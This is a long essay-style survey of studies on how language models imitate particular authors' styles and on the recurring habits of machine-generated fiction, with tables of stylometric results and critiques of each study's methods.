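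The idea addresses the right obstacle, which is the commentary. But it might not produce Kafka's style, because it treats a style as the sum of a place and some favourite books. Other people grew up in that milieu and read Flaubert. In Herrmann's clusters, Schnitzler, Thomas Mann, Hesse and other contemporaries are together on one branch and Kafka is elsewhere. One city's German is also a small amount of text for a model that has to learn the language from nothing. Fine-tuning an existing model on Kafka's own books would be simpler, and putting the books in the prompt would be simpler still.

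Fraser objects instead that even a perfect imitator would be of little use to Kafka scholars, because nobody could read its rules off its weights. He turns this into a paradox, in which the algorithms people can explain don't produce text like Kafka's and people can't explain the ones that do. Lutz's fifty or so instructions are a good example of an algorithm people can explain. But this objection is about usefulness, not likeness, and it may be too pessimistic. A scholar could ask such a model for a thousand new paragraphs, retrain it without one author, and ask again to see what had changed. Scholars have also learned a good deal about Kafka's own rules from his writing, though they could never inspect those rules directly.

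## Imitation when the model is given the author's texts

If a model given only Kafka's name mostly reproduces what he is known for, giving it his books might help. Researchers have tried this approach with novelists, journalists, bloggers and Amazon reviewers. Samples of an author's writing usually bring the imitation closer, but software can usually still distinguish it from the author's own work, and samples beyond the first few make little difference. In a 2026 comparison of six models, the one that came closest to the target texts did so largely by copying from them.

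### Four chatbots and their authors' books

*Out-Heroding Herod?* (Místecký, 2025) compares the output of four GPT-4 chatbots with the books they were given. Three imitate the Czech novelists Karel Čapek, Jaroslav Hašek and Vladislav Vančura, and the fourth imitates Kafka. The Kafka chatbot had ten of his works in Czech translation, about 315,000 words, including *The Trial*, *The Castle* and the long letter to his father. The Hašek chatbot had only *The Good Soldier Švejk*, which is longer than those ten works combined. The Vančura chatbot had only about 121,000 words.

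Místecký asked each chatbot for a 20,000-word text in the author's style. None wrote that much in one answer, so he kept typing "continue" until they reached 20,000 words. He cut each result into 20 samples of 1,000 words and picked 20 random samples of the same length from the author's own books, for 160 samples in all.

He then measured 30 markers in every sample. Most are grammatical, such as the share of adverbs or the share of words in each grammatical case, and a few describe vocabulary or sentence structure. He compared the two sets of samples with the Mann–Whitney U test, which pairs every chatbot sample with every genuine one. Twenty samples in each set make 400 pairs, and U is the number of pairs in which the chatbot's figure is higher. If the chatbot had the author's habits, U would be near 200. A value close to 0 or 400 means the two sets hardly overlap. The test converts U into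 a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large arising by chance if there were no real difference. Místecký counted a marker as different when its p-value was below 0.05.

On this standard, 14 of the 30 markers differed for Čapek, 19 for Hašek, 20 for Vančura and 23 for Kafka. These are some of Kafka's:

| Marker | Kafka chatbot | Kafka in Czech |
|---|---|---|
| Adverbs, share of all words | 7.1% | 12.2% |
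| Verbs, share of all words | 28.2% | 22.4% |
| Passive participles, share of all words | 1.8% | 0.5% |
| Subject case (nominative), share of case forms | 42.9% | 29.9% |
| Indirect-object case (dative), share of case forms | 4.9% | 8.8% |
| Words that occur only once in the sample | 26.1% | 31.3% |
| Thematic concentration | 0.0008 | 0.0328 |

The genuine passage had more adverbs in practically all of the 400 pairs (U = 1), about as clear a gap as such a test can show. Many of the qualifying words that Herrmann counted in Kafka's German are adverbs, so the chatbot seems to have left out much of Kafka's hedging.

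Thematic concentration measures how far the most frequent words in a text are content words (nouns, verbs and adjectives). In most texts the most common words are nearly all grammatical ones, such as "and" or "in", so the scores are small. Kafka's score is about forty times the chatbot's because he stays with a subject and repeats the same few words, as he does on a tiny scale with "nobody" in "The Excursion into the Mountains". A looser version of the measure, which includes more words, shows a similar gap, with 0.0096 for the chatbot and 0.0505 for Kafka, and their scores hardly overlap. The chatbot's vocabulary is also less varied than Kafka's, but it mostly repeated grammatical words while moving from subject to subject.

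The case endings are harder to interpret. A high share of subjects and a low share of objects suggests characters who do things, but seldom to or with anyone. Místecký describes a hero who looks active but whose actions lead nowhere. The chatbot also used passive participles more than three times as often as Kafka, and its words and the gaps between its verbs were longer. These are features of official prose. Místecký suspects that the model drew on general knowledge of Kafka as a writer about offices instead of on the texts. Fraser gave the same explanation for the GPT-4 chapters of *The Trial*, but it is a little surprising here, because the model had the texts.

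All four chatbots used too few interjections and too few words in the vocative, the Czech case for addressing someone. The vocative makes up 2.4% of Čapek's case forms and 0.1% of his chatbot's. Characters in the chatbots' stories evidently talk to one another less, and the narrator reports more. This is partly a difference in content, since scenes with dialogue have more interjections, but how often a narrator lets characters speak is also a matter of style.

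### Weak points in the count

At a threshold of 0.05, thirty tests on two sets of texts with identical habits would yield one or two false "differences" on average. Místecký did not correct for this. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives about 0.0017. With his published p-values, this leaves 6 markers for Čapek, 11 for Hašek, 13 for Kafka and 16 for Vančura. The chatbots still differ from their authors, but Vančura, whose chatbot had by far the smallest collection to work from, replaces Kafka as the worst case. The correction is strict and discards some real differences, so neither ranking is very reliable.

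A more serious problem is that the 20 chatbot samples for each author are slices of one continuous output, so its peculiarities recur across samples and the test counts each recurrence as independent evidence. The Hašek chatbot wrote about a Mr Pěšina and gave its chapters long titles of the form "Chapter 1, in which…". Místecký left those titles in, and they account for much of the surplus of numerals and subject nouns. He also attributes the low rate of the locative, the case for places, to Pěšina staying in one place for most of the book while Švejk is always travelling. Several of the 19 differences found for Hašek therefore come from the plot and chapter titles.

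Místecký notes that because Kafka was read in Czech translation, the results may describe the translator as well as the author. For some markers they must. The 23 differences include the vocative case, the locative case and verbal aspect, but German has neither case, and its verbs don't come in the perfective and imperfective pairs that Czech requires. On these markers, the chatbot is compared with the translator's choices rather than Kafka's. Thematic concentration is probably affected much less, because a translator will usually keep most of the author's repeated nouns.

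Místecký doesn't report how many of the 30 markers differ between Kafka's letter to his father and *The Castle*. The two would surely differ on some, and without that number it is hard to know how bad 23 is. He also has no texts that GPT-4 wrote without being given the books, so his test can't show whether the books helped.

It isn't certain how the chatbots used the books. Místecký says that they trained on them, but not whether this changed GPT-4's weights, and it probably didn't. The four chatbots are publicly available under names such as KA2F, for Kafka, and they look like the "GPTs" that OpenAI lets customers build by writing instructions and uploading files. When a user sends a message to a GPT, software searches the files for passages that seem relevant and adds them to the model's input, without changing the model. If so, GPT-4 would have had a few pages of Kafka in its input at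 any one time. A request for "a text in the author's style" also gives such a search very little to match, because it mentions no character, place or event.

Burrows' Delta gives firmer evidence that the imitations differ from the originals, whatever the reason. Místecký used it in twelve cluster analyses, three for each author, based on the 100 most frequent words, the 100 most frequent letter pairs and the 50 most frequent letter pairs. In nine of them, the chatbot's samples and the author's fell into two cleanly separate groups. They did so even though the samples were only 1,000 words long, and chance variation should blur the groups at that length. Eder recommends roughly 5,000 words.

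### Adding a name, then adding an excerpt

*Beyond the surface* (2025), by George Mikros of Hamad Bin Khalifa University in Qatar, makes one of the comparisons that the Czech test lacks. Mikros had GPT-4o write under three conditions: with no author to imitate, with only the author's name, and with examples of the author's prose in the prompt. The authors were Ernest Hemingway, whose sentences are short and plain, and Mary Shelley, whose sentences are long and emotional. To limit the effect of subject matter, Mikros had the model write all 45 texts on themes that *The Old Man and the Sea* and *Frankenstein* share, such as isolation and guilt.

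He used the 1,000 most frequent words to measure how far each text was from the authors' own work. He also trained a random forest, a classifier in which many simple decision trees vote on the answer. It used a wider set of features, including readability and short sequences of letters and words. Supplying examples brought the imitations closer to the authors' work, but they still overlapped heavily with what GPT-4o wrote when it was not asked to imitate Hemingway or Shelley.

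*Can AI Write Like Hemingway and other great authors*, an article for general readers from Mikros's university, HBKU, says GPT-4o imitates Hemingway's short sentences and spare dialogue, and Shelley's lush description, well enough to satisfy a casual reader. It places the imitations GPT-4o wrote when given examples of each writer's work in a stylistic middle ground, "not quite Hemingway, not quite Shelley, and clearly machine-made."

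Mary Shelley and Hemingway are easy for GPT-4o to imitate from their names alone, because its training data almost certainly included many copies of *Frankenstein* and many quotations from Hemingway. An excerpt therefore adds less for them than it might for an obscure novelist.

Giovannini and Skorinkin (2024), in *Authorial Mimicry by Large Language Models*, give a better idea of how naming an author in the prompt affects the output. They asked GPT-4 for short stories in the style of Edgar Allan Poe, Arnold Bennett and Katherine Mansfield, with no further instructions, and compared the results with ten real stories by each. Because one model imitated several authors, readers can distinguish clichés about a writer from the model's default prose, which they could not do with the GPT-4 chapters of *The Trial*.

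The subject of the imitations changed with the author, but the wording changed much less. Every Poe imitation was a tale of horror or suspense, although Poe wrote in several genres. Giovannini and Skorinkin looked for words that GPT-4 used consistently and the real authors did not. For Mansfield, these included many abstractions, such as "solitude", "essence" and "reality", and words about storytelling, such as "tale" and "narrative". The other imitations also used these kinds of words, which the real authors rarely did. Giovannini and Skorinkin conclude that GPT-4 imitated an author's themes while its style stayed mostly the same. Their study is preliminary and covers one model and three authors, but it agrees with Mikros's results, in which the wording shifted only when the model was given an excerpt, and then only partly.

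### A human opponent

In *Analyzing Large Language Models' pastiche ability*, Dinu, Florescu and Dinu (2025) compared six models with a human imitator, Radu Albala. Albala had written an ending to *Sub pecetea tainei* ("Under the Seal of Secrecy"), a novel that Mateiu Caragiale left unfinished at his death in 1936. He meant to fool the experts, and when a rumour spread through Romanian literary circles in the 1970s that the ending had been found, people briefly thought it might be genuine. The researchers told each model that it was Caragiale, gave it the unfinished novel of about 63,000 characters, and asked for 18,000 more.

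One of their measures compares how often two texts use various kinds of function words, and gives a higher score to a closer match. Albala's continuation scored 0.66 against Caragiale's novel, and the models scored between 0.47 and 0.63. The best model came quite close to a professional who had studied Caragiale for years. Without a score for two genuine Caragiale novels, though, it is hard to judge how good 0.66 is.

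The gap is much wider in Dinu and colleagues' close reading of the continuations. Caragiale's novel alternates between two first-person narrators. Albala kept the alternation. WizardLM-2 wrote in the third person throughout, while Qwen 2.5, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 used a single narrator. ChatGPT-4o and Claude Haiku kept two but switched between them in the wrong places. The models used words that suited the period but gave them modern spellings, though the novel they were given was full of archaic forms. Caragiale's many quotations in French, Latin and German almost disappeared. Every model's continuation also had grammatical mistakes, which are rare in machine-written English.

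Most of the machine endings were happy. The exception was Gemini's, in which the heroine dies. Gemini was also the only model whose safety filters Dinu and colleagues had been able to turn off. They think the filters may explain the happy endings, but a single exception is weak evidence.

Dinu and colleagues trained a classifier on Caragiale, Albala and the machine texts, and it gave Albala's continuation a 57% probability of being by Albala and 28% of being by Caragiale. The classifier thus attributed to Albala a pastiche that had convinced literary people. A machine imitation that a classifier detects might likewise satisfy many readers, though the evidence from human judges is mixed. According to The Decoder's *AI models can mimic famous authors' writing styles using just two books*, experts strongly preferred human passages to those that GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote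 from samples, while lay readers were more evenly divided.

### Longer imitations

Two of the exceptions in Místecký's cluster analyses involve the first two pieces from the Hašek chatbot. When the texts were clustered by their 100 most common letter pairs, these pieces fell among Hašek's own. With the 50 most common pairs, they were at the edge of the chatbot's group, close to one genuine passage. None of the other 18 pieces came that close.

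The first piece sounds like Hašek. Pěšina sets off for town with a loaf, an onion and a book called *One Hundred Ways to Look Important*. An official detains him for looking as if he wanted to enter without intent, which breaks an ordinance on the intentional movement of citizens. In the second piece he is in a railway carriage with a man in a top hat who feeds croissants to a fox, and the conductor has a tuning fork instead of a whistle. Místecký takes this as the first sign that the chatbot is drifting from Hašek. Hašek's humour depends on slightly absurd versions of real regulations, and the fox isn't connected to any regulation.

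Such drift is likely because each time the user types "continue", the model predicts the next words from its entire input, which consists more and more of its own earlier text. If the style slips a little in the second chapter, the model has that slip as an example when it writes the third. The other chatbots had different problems. The Čapek chatbot finished its story early and, when Místecký asked for more, added short stories and essays about the same hero. The Vančura chatbot ended its novel several times. Místecký acknowledges that he could have reminded the chatbots of the style as they went along.

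In *Analysis of persona assigned LLMs*, Pascu and Trăușan-Matu (2025) asked the free version of ChatGPT, running GPT-4, for a story in the style of the "Sirens" chapter of James Joyce's *Ulysses*. They then prompted it with "Continue the story" about 15 times, until the result was as long as the chapter, some 12,000 words. For E. M. Forster's *A Room with a View*, they needed 56 steps to match the length of the whole novel. They supplied no text from either book, so these experiments test imitation from the author's name and the book's title alone.

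The Forster imitation matched the novel well in average word length and variety of vocabulary, but its sentences were shorter, with fewer nested clauses, and its rhythm was more even. The Joyce imitation also had shorter sentences than the original, and a poorer vocabulary. "Sirens" is full of words that Joyce invented or altered to imitate music, but the imitation had no invented words. A model can easily invent words when asked, but it is very unlikely to start doing so when it is continuing a story for the fifteenth time, after fourteen instalments of ordinary English.

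Pascu and Trăușan-Matu do not claim statistical significance, and they compared each long text as a whole, so early and late passages were averaged together. The evidence for drift is therefore two samples out of twenty from one chatbot, plus a mechanism that makes drift plausible. A better test would compare the first thousand words of many imitations with the tenth thousand, and would supply the author's text again at each step for half of them. Supplying the text again might be an easy way to prevent drift.

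### Examples from everyday writers

Famous authors complicate the comparison between giving a model an author's name and giving it a sample, because the model was already trained on their work. *Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using the writing of 400 ordinary people: 150 who wrote emails at the energy company Enron, 100 bloggers, 100 users of the forum site Reddit and 50 news journalists. GPT-4.1 summarized each text, and another model then turned the summary back into a full text, with either no samples of the person's writing or five. This keeps the content nearly constant, so any improvement should come from the samples.

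They trained classifiers on other texts by the same people and counted how often the right author was among the classifier's first five guesses. These are the figures for GPT-4o, with the score for the authors' real texts as a ceiling:

| Kind of writing | No samples | Five samples | The authors' real texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 83.9% | 86.6% | 94.9% |
| Emails | 28.6% | 59.7% | 79.8% |
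| Blogs | 17.2% | 39.4% | 95.5% |
| Forum posts | 18.8% | 27.1% | 89.7% |

Five samples of the author's writing doubled the score for emails and blogs but barely changed it for news. GPT-4o scored 84% on news without seeing any of the journalist's work. Each journalist covers a particular field, so a classifier can recognise the writer from the subject. Blogs are a better test of style, and there the imitations remained far below the ceiling.

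Wang and colleagues also used other measures, which don't always agree. A verification model, which predicts whether the same person wrote two texts, accepted 64% of the forum posts GPT-4o wrote with samples but only 19% of its blog posts, the reverse of the order in the table. GPTZero, a commercial AI detector, classified 17% of the emails GPT-4o wrote with five samples as human, and fewer than 1% of its news, blog and forum texts. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better, at 54% for emails and around 20% for the rest. Wang and colleagues suspect that GPTZero is particularly good at detecting text from OpenAI's models.

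They then varied the samples. Going from two samples to ten changed the results very little. Choosing samples on the same topic as the text to be written made the results worse. For emails, the share with the right author among the first five guesses fell from 69% to 36%, averaged over three models. They attribute this to a narrow selection leaving out much of what is characteristic of a person. Samples of matching length helped slightly on the two authorship measures and hurt on a third, which counts words by grammatical and psychological category. Giving the model the first 50 words or so of the real text made its continuation more likely to pass the detector, but the authorship scores rose in some genres and fell in others.

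In *How Well Do LLMs Imitate Human Writing Style?*, Jemama and Kumar (2025) tested five models from the Llama, Qwen and Mixtral families. The models matched an author's style up to 23.5 times as often when given a few samples of the author's writing as when given none. When they continued an author's text, the match with the author's style was 99.9%.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in the measures and the kinds of writing studied. Jemama and Kumar worked with academic essays. Wang and colleagues' verification model accepted at least 95% of the news articles written with samples, and news was their most formal kind of writing. Jemama and Kumar's method compares short sequences of letters together with a neural network's representation of the text. Letter sequences reflect vocabulary, and an essay's continuation shares its topic, and so its vocabulary, with the opening.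 A ratio such as 23.5 can also exaggerate the improvement if the rate without samples is close to zero. Settling the matter would require running one study's method on the other's texts.

The two studies agree on another point. Jemama and Kumar measured perplexity, the exponential of the average penalty a language model receives for each token. A perplexity of 15 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 15 equally likely tokens. The human essays averaged 29.5 and the successful imitations 15.2. The imitations matched the authors in the features used to test likeness but were still much more predictable from word to word. Such a test can therefore give flat prose a high score.

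### Copying the samples

Tests on literary authors tend to use older models. *Decoding AI Authorship* (2026) covers Walt Whitman, William Wordsworth and two American presidents, but it used GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all from 2024, and gave them no writing samples. The design of *Measuring Embedding Sensitivity to Authorial Style in French* (2026) would suit a test of newer models. Three models rewrote Stéphane Tufféry's many accounts of a single bus journey through Paris in the styles of other French authors, so every imitation tells the same story. The study's purpose, however, was to find out whether a neural network's representations of a text reflect its style.

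The best evidence on more recent models comes from a study of Amazon product reviews. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026) tested six models that were current in January 2026. It selected 100 of 2,144 reviewers, those whose reviews were most alike in style. A model received three reviews by one person, about 2,100 words in all, and had to write a new one of 600 to 900 words about a different type of product. One prompt told the model to learn the style. The other told it to pay attention to sentence rhythm, vocabulary, level of detail and tone, and not to copy phrases or sentences.

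They scored the results with a neural network that turns a text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts by the same person end up close together. Two reviews by one person were on average 0.20 apart, and two by different people 0.37. A threshold of 0.26 best separated the two cases, so an imitation counted as a success if it was closer than that to the samples. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for the simple request and the second for the detailed one.

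| Model | Distance from the samples | Successes | Sentences copied whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.31 / 0.30 | 29% / 36% | 743 / 690 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.38 / 0.37 | 2% / 3% | 11 / 17 |
| GPT 5.2 | 0.45 / 0.45 | 0% / 0% | 2 / 3 |
| GPT 5.2 Pro | 0.47 / 0.45 | 0% / 0% | 13 / 1 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0% / 0% | 34 / 47 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.45 / 0.53 | 3% / 0% | 38 / 2 |

The longer request helped a little in four cases, made no difference to GPT 5.2 and made Grok noticeably worse. Every model except Gemini 3 Pro wrote reviews about as far from the target writer's as a different person's would be, or farther. Gupta and Ishihara chose unusually consistent writers, whose own reviews were only 0.13 apart, so an average reviewer would probably have been harder to imitate.

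Gemini's lead is much less impressive in light of the last column. It copied hundreds of sentences word for word, and kept doing so when told not to. In other places it changed only the noun. One reviewer had written "Convincing fitbit to implement it is the hard part", and Gemini replaced "fitbit" with "the developers". Gupta and Ishihara conclude that most of its apparent skill was reuse. They didn't check this by deleting the copied sentences and measuring the distance again, but with this much copying it is the most likely explanation. The sentences came from the samples in the request, so this differs from verbatim recall of training text.

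Reviewers naturally repeat pet phrases, such as a promise to buy the product again. Gupta and Ishihara split each person's six reviews into two groups of three and found 58 identical sentences between the groups across the 100 people. The other five models repeated fewer whole sentences than that, and GPT 5.2 copied almost none even when copying was not forbidden. An imitator who avoids every phrase the author has used also loses part of the style. Neither the embedding distance nor the copying count is enough by itself, since a model can get a low distance by copying and a low count by not imitating at all.

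The more alike a reviewer's six reviews were, the closer the imitations came. The correlation was 0.66 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.5, and it was too weak to be statistically significant only for DeepSeek 3.2. Having an unusual style made no reliable difference. If this holds for fiction, the variety in Kafka's style is an obstacle, since his sentences are much longer in some pieces than in others, but its strangeness in itself is not. A model might do better with *The Trial* alone than with the ten assorted works behind Místecký's chatbot. But Wang and colleagues found that samples on a single topic made imitations worse, so supplying only the courtroom scenes would probably be a mistake.

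## What makes generated fiction flat

The imitations in the last two sections often reverted toward the same default prose, whichever author they imitated. That prose has habits in everything from single words to whole plots, and researchers have counted many of them. Most of the counts describe models from 2024. Counts from 2026 show that one notorious habit has nearly vanished from OpenAI's models, while another has become far more common.

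### Favourite words and phrases

Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, collected 12,000 English texts in six genres, including fiction, and took two consecutive passages of about 500 words from each. They gave a model the first passage, asked it to continue for 500 words in the same style, tone and diction, and compared the result with the real second passage. GPT-4o used "camaraderie" 162 times as often as the human writers, "tapestry" 155 times and "intricate" 119 times. "Tapestry" appeared in 23% of its continuations. One continuation contained the sentence "The camaraderie was palpable", which would go unnoticed in a single novel. These words are ordinary enough in fiction, but GPT-4o also used them in news reports and television scripts.

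Generated fiction has its own stock phrases. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2024), in *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B write 1,057 paragraphs, about three quarters of them literary fiction. The word "unspoken" appeared in roughly 15% of the paragraphs. Other recurring phrases described thick air, something hanging in the air, darting eyes, and a sense of unease settling in the pit of someone's stomach. Models from all three companies used these phrases, even though the prompt told them to avoid clichés and ornamental language.

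Names also recur in generated fiction. People who read a lot of it complain that Elara Voss and Sarah Chen appear in story after story. According to *The AI Fiction Paradox* (2026), stereotyped names also recurred across models in stories about Black experience. Filler phrases repeat too. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) counted "one of the most" 2,787 times in its machine texts and 870 times in its human ones.

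The best-known formula is "not X but Y", which denies one thing in order to assert another. In one of Chakrabarty and colleagues' machine-generated paragraphs, a tired mother sees a woman reading alone in a café and feels a pang. "It wasn't jealousy. It was the realization that" her care for her children had confined her. Nobody had suggested jealousy, so the denial serves only to make the realization sound like a discovery. *Not X, but When* (2026) studies the same construction as a tic in Mandarin. Human writers use it too. One of the professional writers who corrected these paragraphs gave a doctor a new opening in which pain was his forte, "Not inflicting it, that is, but resolving it." Here the denial serves a purpose, since the contrast is a small joke about doctors.

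### Sentence shapes

Reinhart and colleagues counted 66 grammatical and rhetorical features. The largest gap was in present participle clauses, which use an "-ing" verb to attach one action to another, as in "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring, evading Show's heavy blows." GPT-4o used them 5.3 times as often as the human writers. It used "that" clauses as subjects 2.6 times as often, and nominalizations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development") 2.1 times as often. It used the passive without a stated agent about half as often.

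The participles probably hurt a story most. "She opened the letter, her hands trembling, realizing he had lied" presents three events as one moment, so the writer never has to decide which came first or which caused which. The nominalizations turn people's actions into things. They are normal in a report, but *llm style*, a page of Reinhart's notes, reports that the dense, academic style persisted even when the prompt was fiction or a TV script.

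Larger models were no closer to human writing than smaller ones. The Llama 3 base models used most of these features at roughly human rates, so the differences probably come from later training.

Generated text can also repeat grammatical patterns while the words vary. In *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024) replaced every word with its part of speech and looked for frequently repeated sequences, which they call syntactic templates. "A romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class" share only the word "a", but both run article, adjective, noun, preposition, article, adjective, noun. When models summarised film reviews, 95% of the summaries contained at least one template six words long, compared with an average of 38% for human texts on the same films. Changing the temperature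 of an open model, OLMo-7B, hardly affected its percentage, because swapping one adjective for another leaves the sequence the same.

Film summaries are formulaic, and in medical reviews the human authors reached 83%. Fiction has its own templates too. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that the grammatical pattern shared by "a mix of pride and", "a flicker of hope or" and "a pang of nostalgia and" was more common in the machine paragraphs than in the published ones that had inspired them. The pattern lets a model name two emotions without showing either, and the professional writers changed it 54% of the time.

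### Plot: the second left

In Kafka's story "Give It Up!", a man hurrying to the station loses his way and asks a policeman for directions. The policeman tells him to give it up and turns away. For *Echoes in AI*, Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 the story up to the policeman's reply and had it write 100 endings. None resembled Kafka's. In 50 of them the policeman says to take the second left, in 18 the second right, and in others he walks the man to the station. Sixteen endings use a bakery as a landmark. Each ending is reasonable, if slightly dull, and only comparing them shows how similar they are.

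To measure this, Xu and colleagues cut a story into short segments. For each segment $i$, they showed a model only the first $j$ segments of the story, sampled 20 continuations, and had GPT-4 check how many contained a similar plot event. That share is $p_{i,j}$. They repeated this for every earlier point in the story and combined the shares into a score:

$$SG_i = \frac{-\sum_{j=1}^{i-1}\lambda^{j}\log p_{i,j}}{\sum_{j=1}^{i-1}\lambda^{j}}$$

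The constant λ is 0.9, so an event that a model already produces from the opening lines counts slightly more than one it produces later. If a story's third segment appears in 10 of 20 continuations written from the first segment and in 16 of 20 written from the first two, its score is about 0.47. If it appears in only one of 20 both times, the score is 3.0. In one human story, everyone in a block of flats gets a note that reads "DUCK!", and a woman comes out of the last door holding one that reads "Goose." That ending scored 13.82, which is the value you get if you replace a share of zero with one in a million.

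Xu and colleagues used a score meant to measure surprise on 100 stories, half of them from a Reddit writing forum and half plot summaries of TV episodes. Human stories scored much higher than those GPT-4 and Llama 3 wrote from the same prompts. There is partial evidence that the score measures surprise: four people rated 159 segments of Llama 3's stories, and their average rating correlated at 0.55 with the score.

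The test does favour human writers, because it compares every story with machine continuations, so a person can score well just by being unlike GPT-4. A fairer test would ask 100 people to finish "Give It Up!", and some of them would surely send the man left. The comparison between models is more convincing, and it shows that two companies' models drew on much the same events. When Xu and colleagues scored Llama 3's stories against GPT-4's continuations, the scores rose by only 0.6 for the TV plots and 1.6 for the Reddit stories, while the gap between Llama 3 and the human authors was more than 6.

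The jump from 3.0 to 13.8 also means that an average depends heavily on how many segments never recur. For example, Xu and colleagues tried to reduce repetition by having GPT-4 write a story piece by piece, sampling 100 candidates at each step and keeping the highest-scoring one. The story matched the human level when they checked it against 20 continuations. Checking it against 100 revealed more echoes, and it scored 3.8, which was 6.4 below a person's story on the same prompt.

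### One model against many people

The same contrast appears when researchers compare whole stories. *Stylometric comparisons of human versus AI-generated creative writing* (O'Sullivan, 2025) applied Burrows' Delta, using the 100 most frequent words, to stories collected by Nina Beguš. People recruited online wrote 250 of them, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote 80, and Llama 3 70B wrote 50. Every story continues one of two prompts in which somebody falls in love with an artificial human. Each model's stories clustered tightly, while the human stories spread widely. GPT-4's stories clustered more tightly than GPT-3.5's, a few of which fell among the human ones.

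The stories were only 150 to 500 words long, too short for Delta to place any single one reliably. A more basic problem is that many people wrote the 250 human stories, while each model is in effect a single author. Eighty stories by one person would also cluster. O'Sullivan's result therefore shows that a model has a consistent style of its own, but not that this style is narrower than one person's.

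*StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) extends the evidence to five newer models. A model inferred a writing prompt from each of 10,272 published short stories, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 then wrote their own stories from the prompts. The resulting collection averages about 4,750 words a story. Another model drew up 304 questions about storytelling, such as how often a story jumps in time, and Gemini 3 Flash answered them for every story. Its answers agreed well with human answers on a sample of 240.

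| Feature of the story | Five models | Human authors |
|---|---|---|
| The narrator explains the theme | 77% | 52% |
| There are no subplots | 79% | 57% |
| The protagonist's choices decide the outcome | 69% | 46% |
| It resolves in inner understanding or acceptance | 47% | 27% |
| The protagonist is morally ambivalent | 38% | 59% |
| Emotion comes through bodily sensation | 81% | 38% |
| The text names emotions outright | 8% | 29% |
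| The text refers to specific works or authors | 24% | 47% |
| The narrator addresses the reader | 7% | 28% |

The models follow the workshop rule "show, don't tell" when describing emotion, where human authors often ignore it, but break it when handling theme, where it matters more. Where a person writes that a character felt afraid, the models describe a tight chest and a cold sweat, then have the narrator explain what the experience meant. But more than half of the human narrators also comment on the theme, so no single feature is enough to identify a machine-written story. Russell and colleagues trained a classifier on the 257 questions that don't concern style, and it separated human from machine stories with a score of 93.2% on a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms.

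Each model's average story was closer to every other model's average than to the human one. O'Sullivan's problem of one author against many can't explain that, because the five models come from five companies. The human stories also lay 22% farther from their own average than the machine stories did from theirs. The human stories had an advantage, though, because editors had already chosen them for anthologies, while the comparison used every model's first attempt. *The AI Fiction Paradox* adds that the same model produces markedly different fiction depending on the prompt and the working method, so the table shows what models do by default, not the best they can do.

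### What professional writers cross out

To find out what is wrong with such prose, Chakrabarty and colleagues paid professional writers to fix it. Eight writers with training in creative writing first edited 200 machine-generated paragraphs and labelled each fault in their own words. The researchers merged the 50 labels into seven categories. Eighteen writers, three of whom had taken part in the first round, then made 8,035 edits to the full set of paragraphs.

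| Fault | Share of edits | The model's words | The writer's change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awkward word choice | 28% | The sky "seemed to hover" | It "hovered" |
| Poor sentence structure | 20% | Laughter grows louder while words slur "like a sloppy melody" | "He laughed more loudly. His words started to slur" |
| Needless exposition | 18% | An expressway is "a concrete behemoth" with shadows over a "desolate landscape" | It "cast a long shadow" |
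| Cliché | 17% | Loneliness "settled over her like a heavy blanket" | "Her mother would never come back." |
| Purple prose | The last three share about 17% | Sobs leave "a residue of weary resilience" | "She cried." |
| Lack of specific detail | | "Whispered concerns" begin a doctor's "fall from grace" | A new opening about the pains he treats |
| Inconsistent tense | | Snowflakes "began to drift" | They "drifted" |

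Most edits were small, and 74% were replacements, 18% deletions and 8% insertions. Insertions were rarer but could matter more. One machine-written paragraph describes a father and daughter at a Japanese restaurant, where "the hum of conversation mingles with the clinking of chopsticks" and the chef's eyes twinkle "beneath a stern brow". The writer who edited it cut the chopsticks and added that the two had been coming for two years, since the narrator's mother died. This gave them a reason to be at this particular restaurant, which was missing from the model's generic description.

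The categories overlap. Three writers objected to numbers "glaring back at me like an unsolvable riddle", but two marked it as cliché and one as needless exposition. On the same 50 paragraphs, one writer averaged 9.4 edits and the other two about six. The three models did equally badly, averaging about 4.5 out of 10 for fiction before editing. The writers knew a machine had written everything they saw, and had no human paragraphs to correct. An editor can find something to fix in anybody's draft, so the list is much better evidence of what the faults are than of how far human writers avoid them.

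### Too many images

Some of these faults are opposites, since bland prose lacks detail and purple prose is overloaded. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) gives an example of blandness. A painter wakes after an uncanny episode in which a painted room seemed to enter ordinary life. The human author continues, "He smelled bacon frying in the kitchen and knew Paul must be cooking breakfast." A model with full chat training has him sit up slowly, "joints creaking", and feel "strangely refreshed". The creaking joints could belong to any character getting out of bed, whereas the bacon is particular to this house and this morning and makes the night before seem odder.

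The most famous example of the opposite fault is a story that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted in March 2025. An unreleased OpenAI model wrote it when asked for a metafictional story (one that draws attention to its own making) about AI and grief. The narrator is a language model that invents Mila, a woman grieving for a man called Kai. Altman wrote that this was the first time something written by AI had really struck him. The novelist Jeanette Winterson, writing in The Guardian, called the story beautiful and moving.

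The blogger nostalgebraist was much less enthusiastic in the essay "hydrogen jukeboxes". The title is a phrase from Allen Ginsberg's poem "Howl" that joins two unrelated things, and Ginsberg called the jolt this produces an "eyeball kick". The blogger argues that OpenAI's model, like the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1, uses so many eyeball kicks in its fiction that they become a formula.

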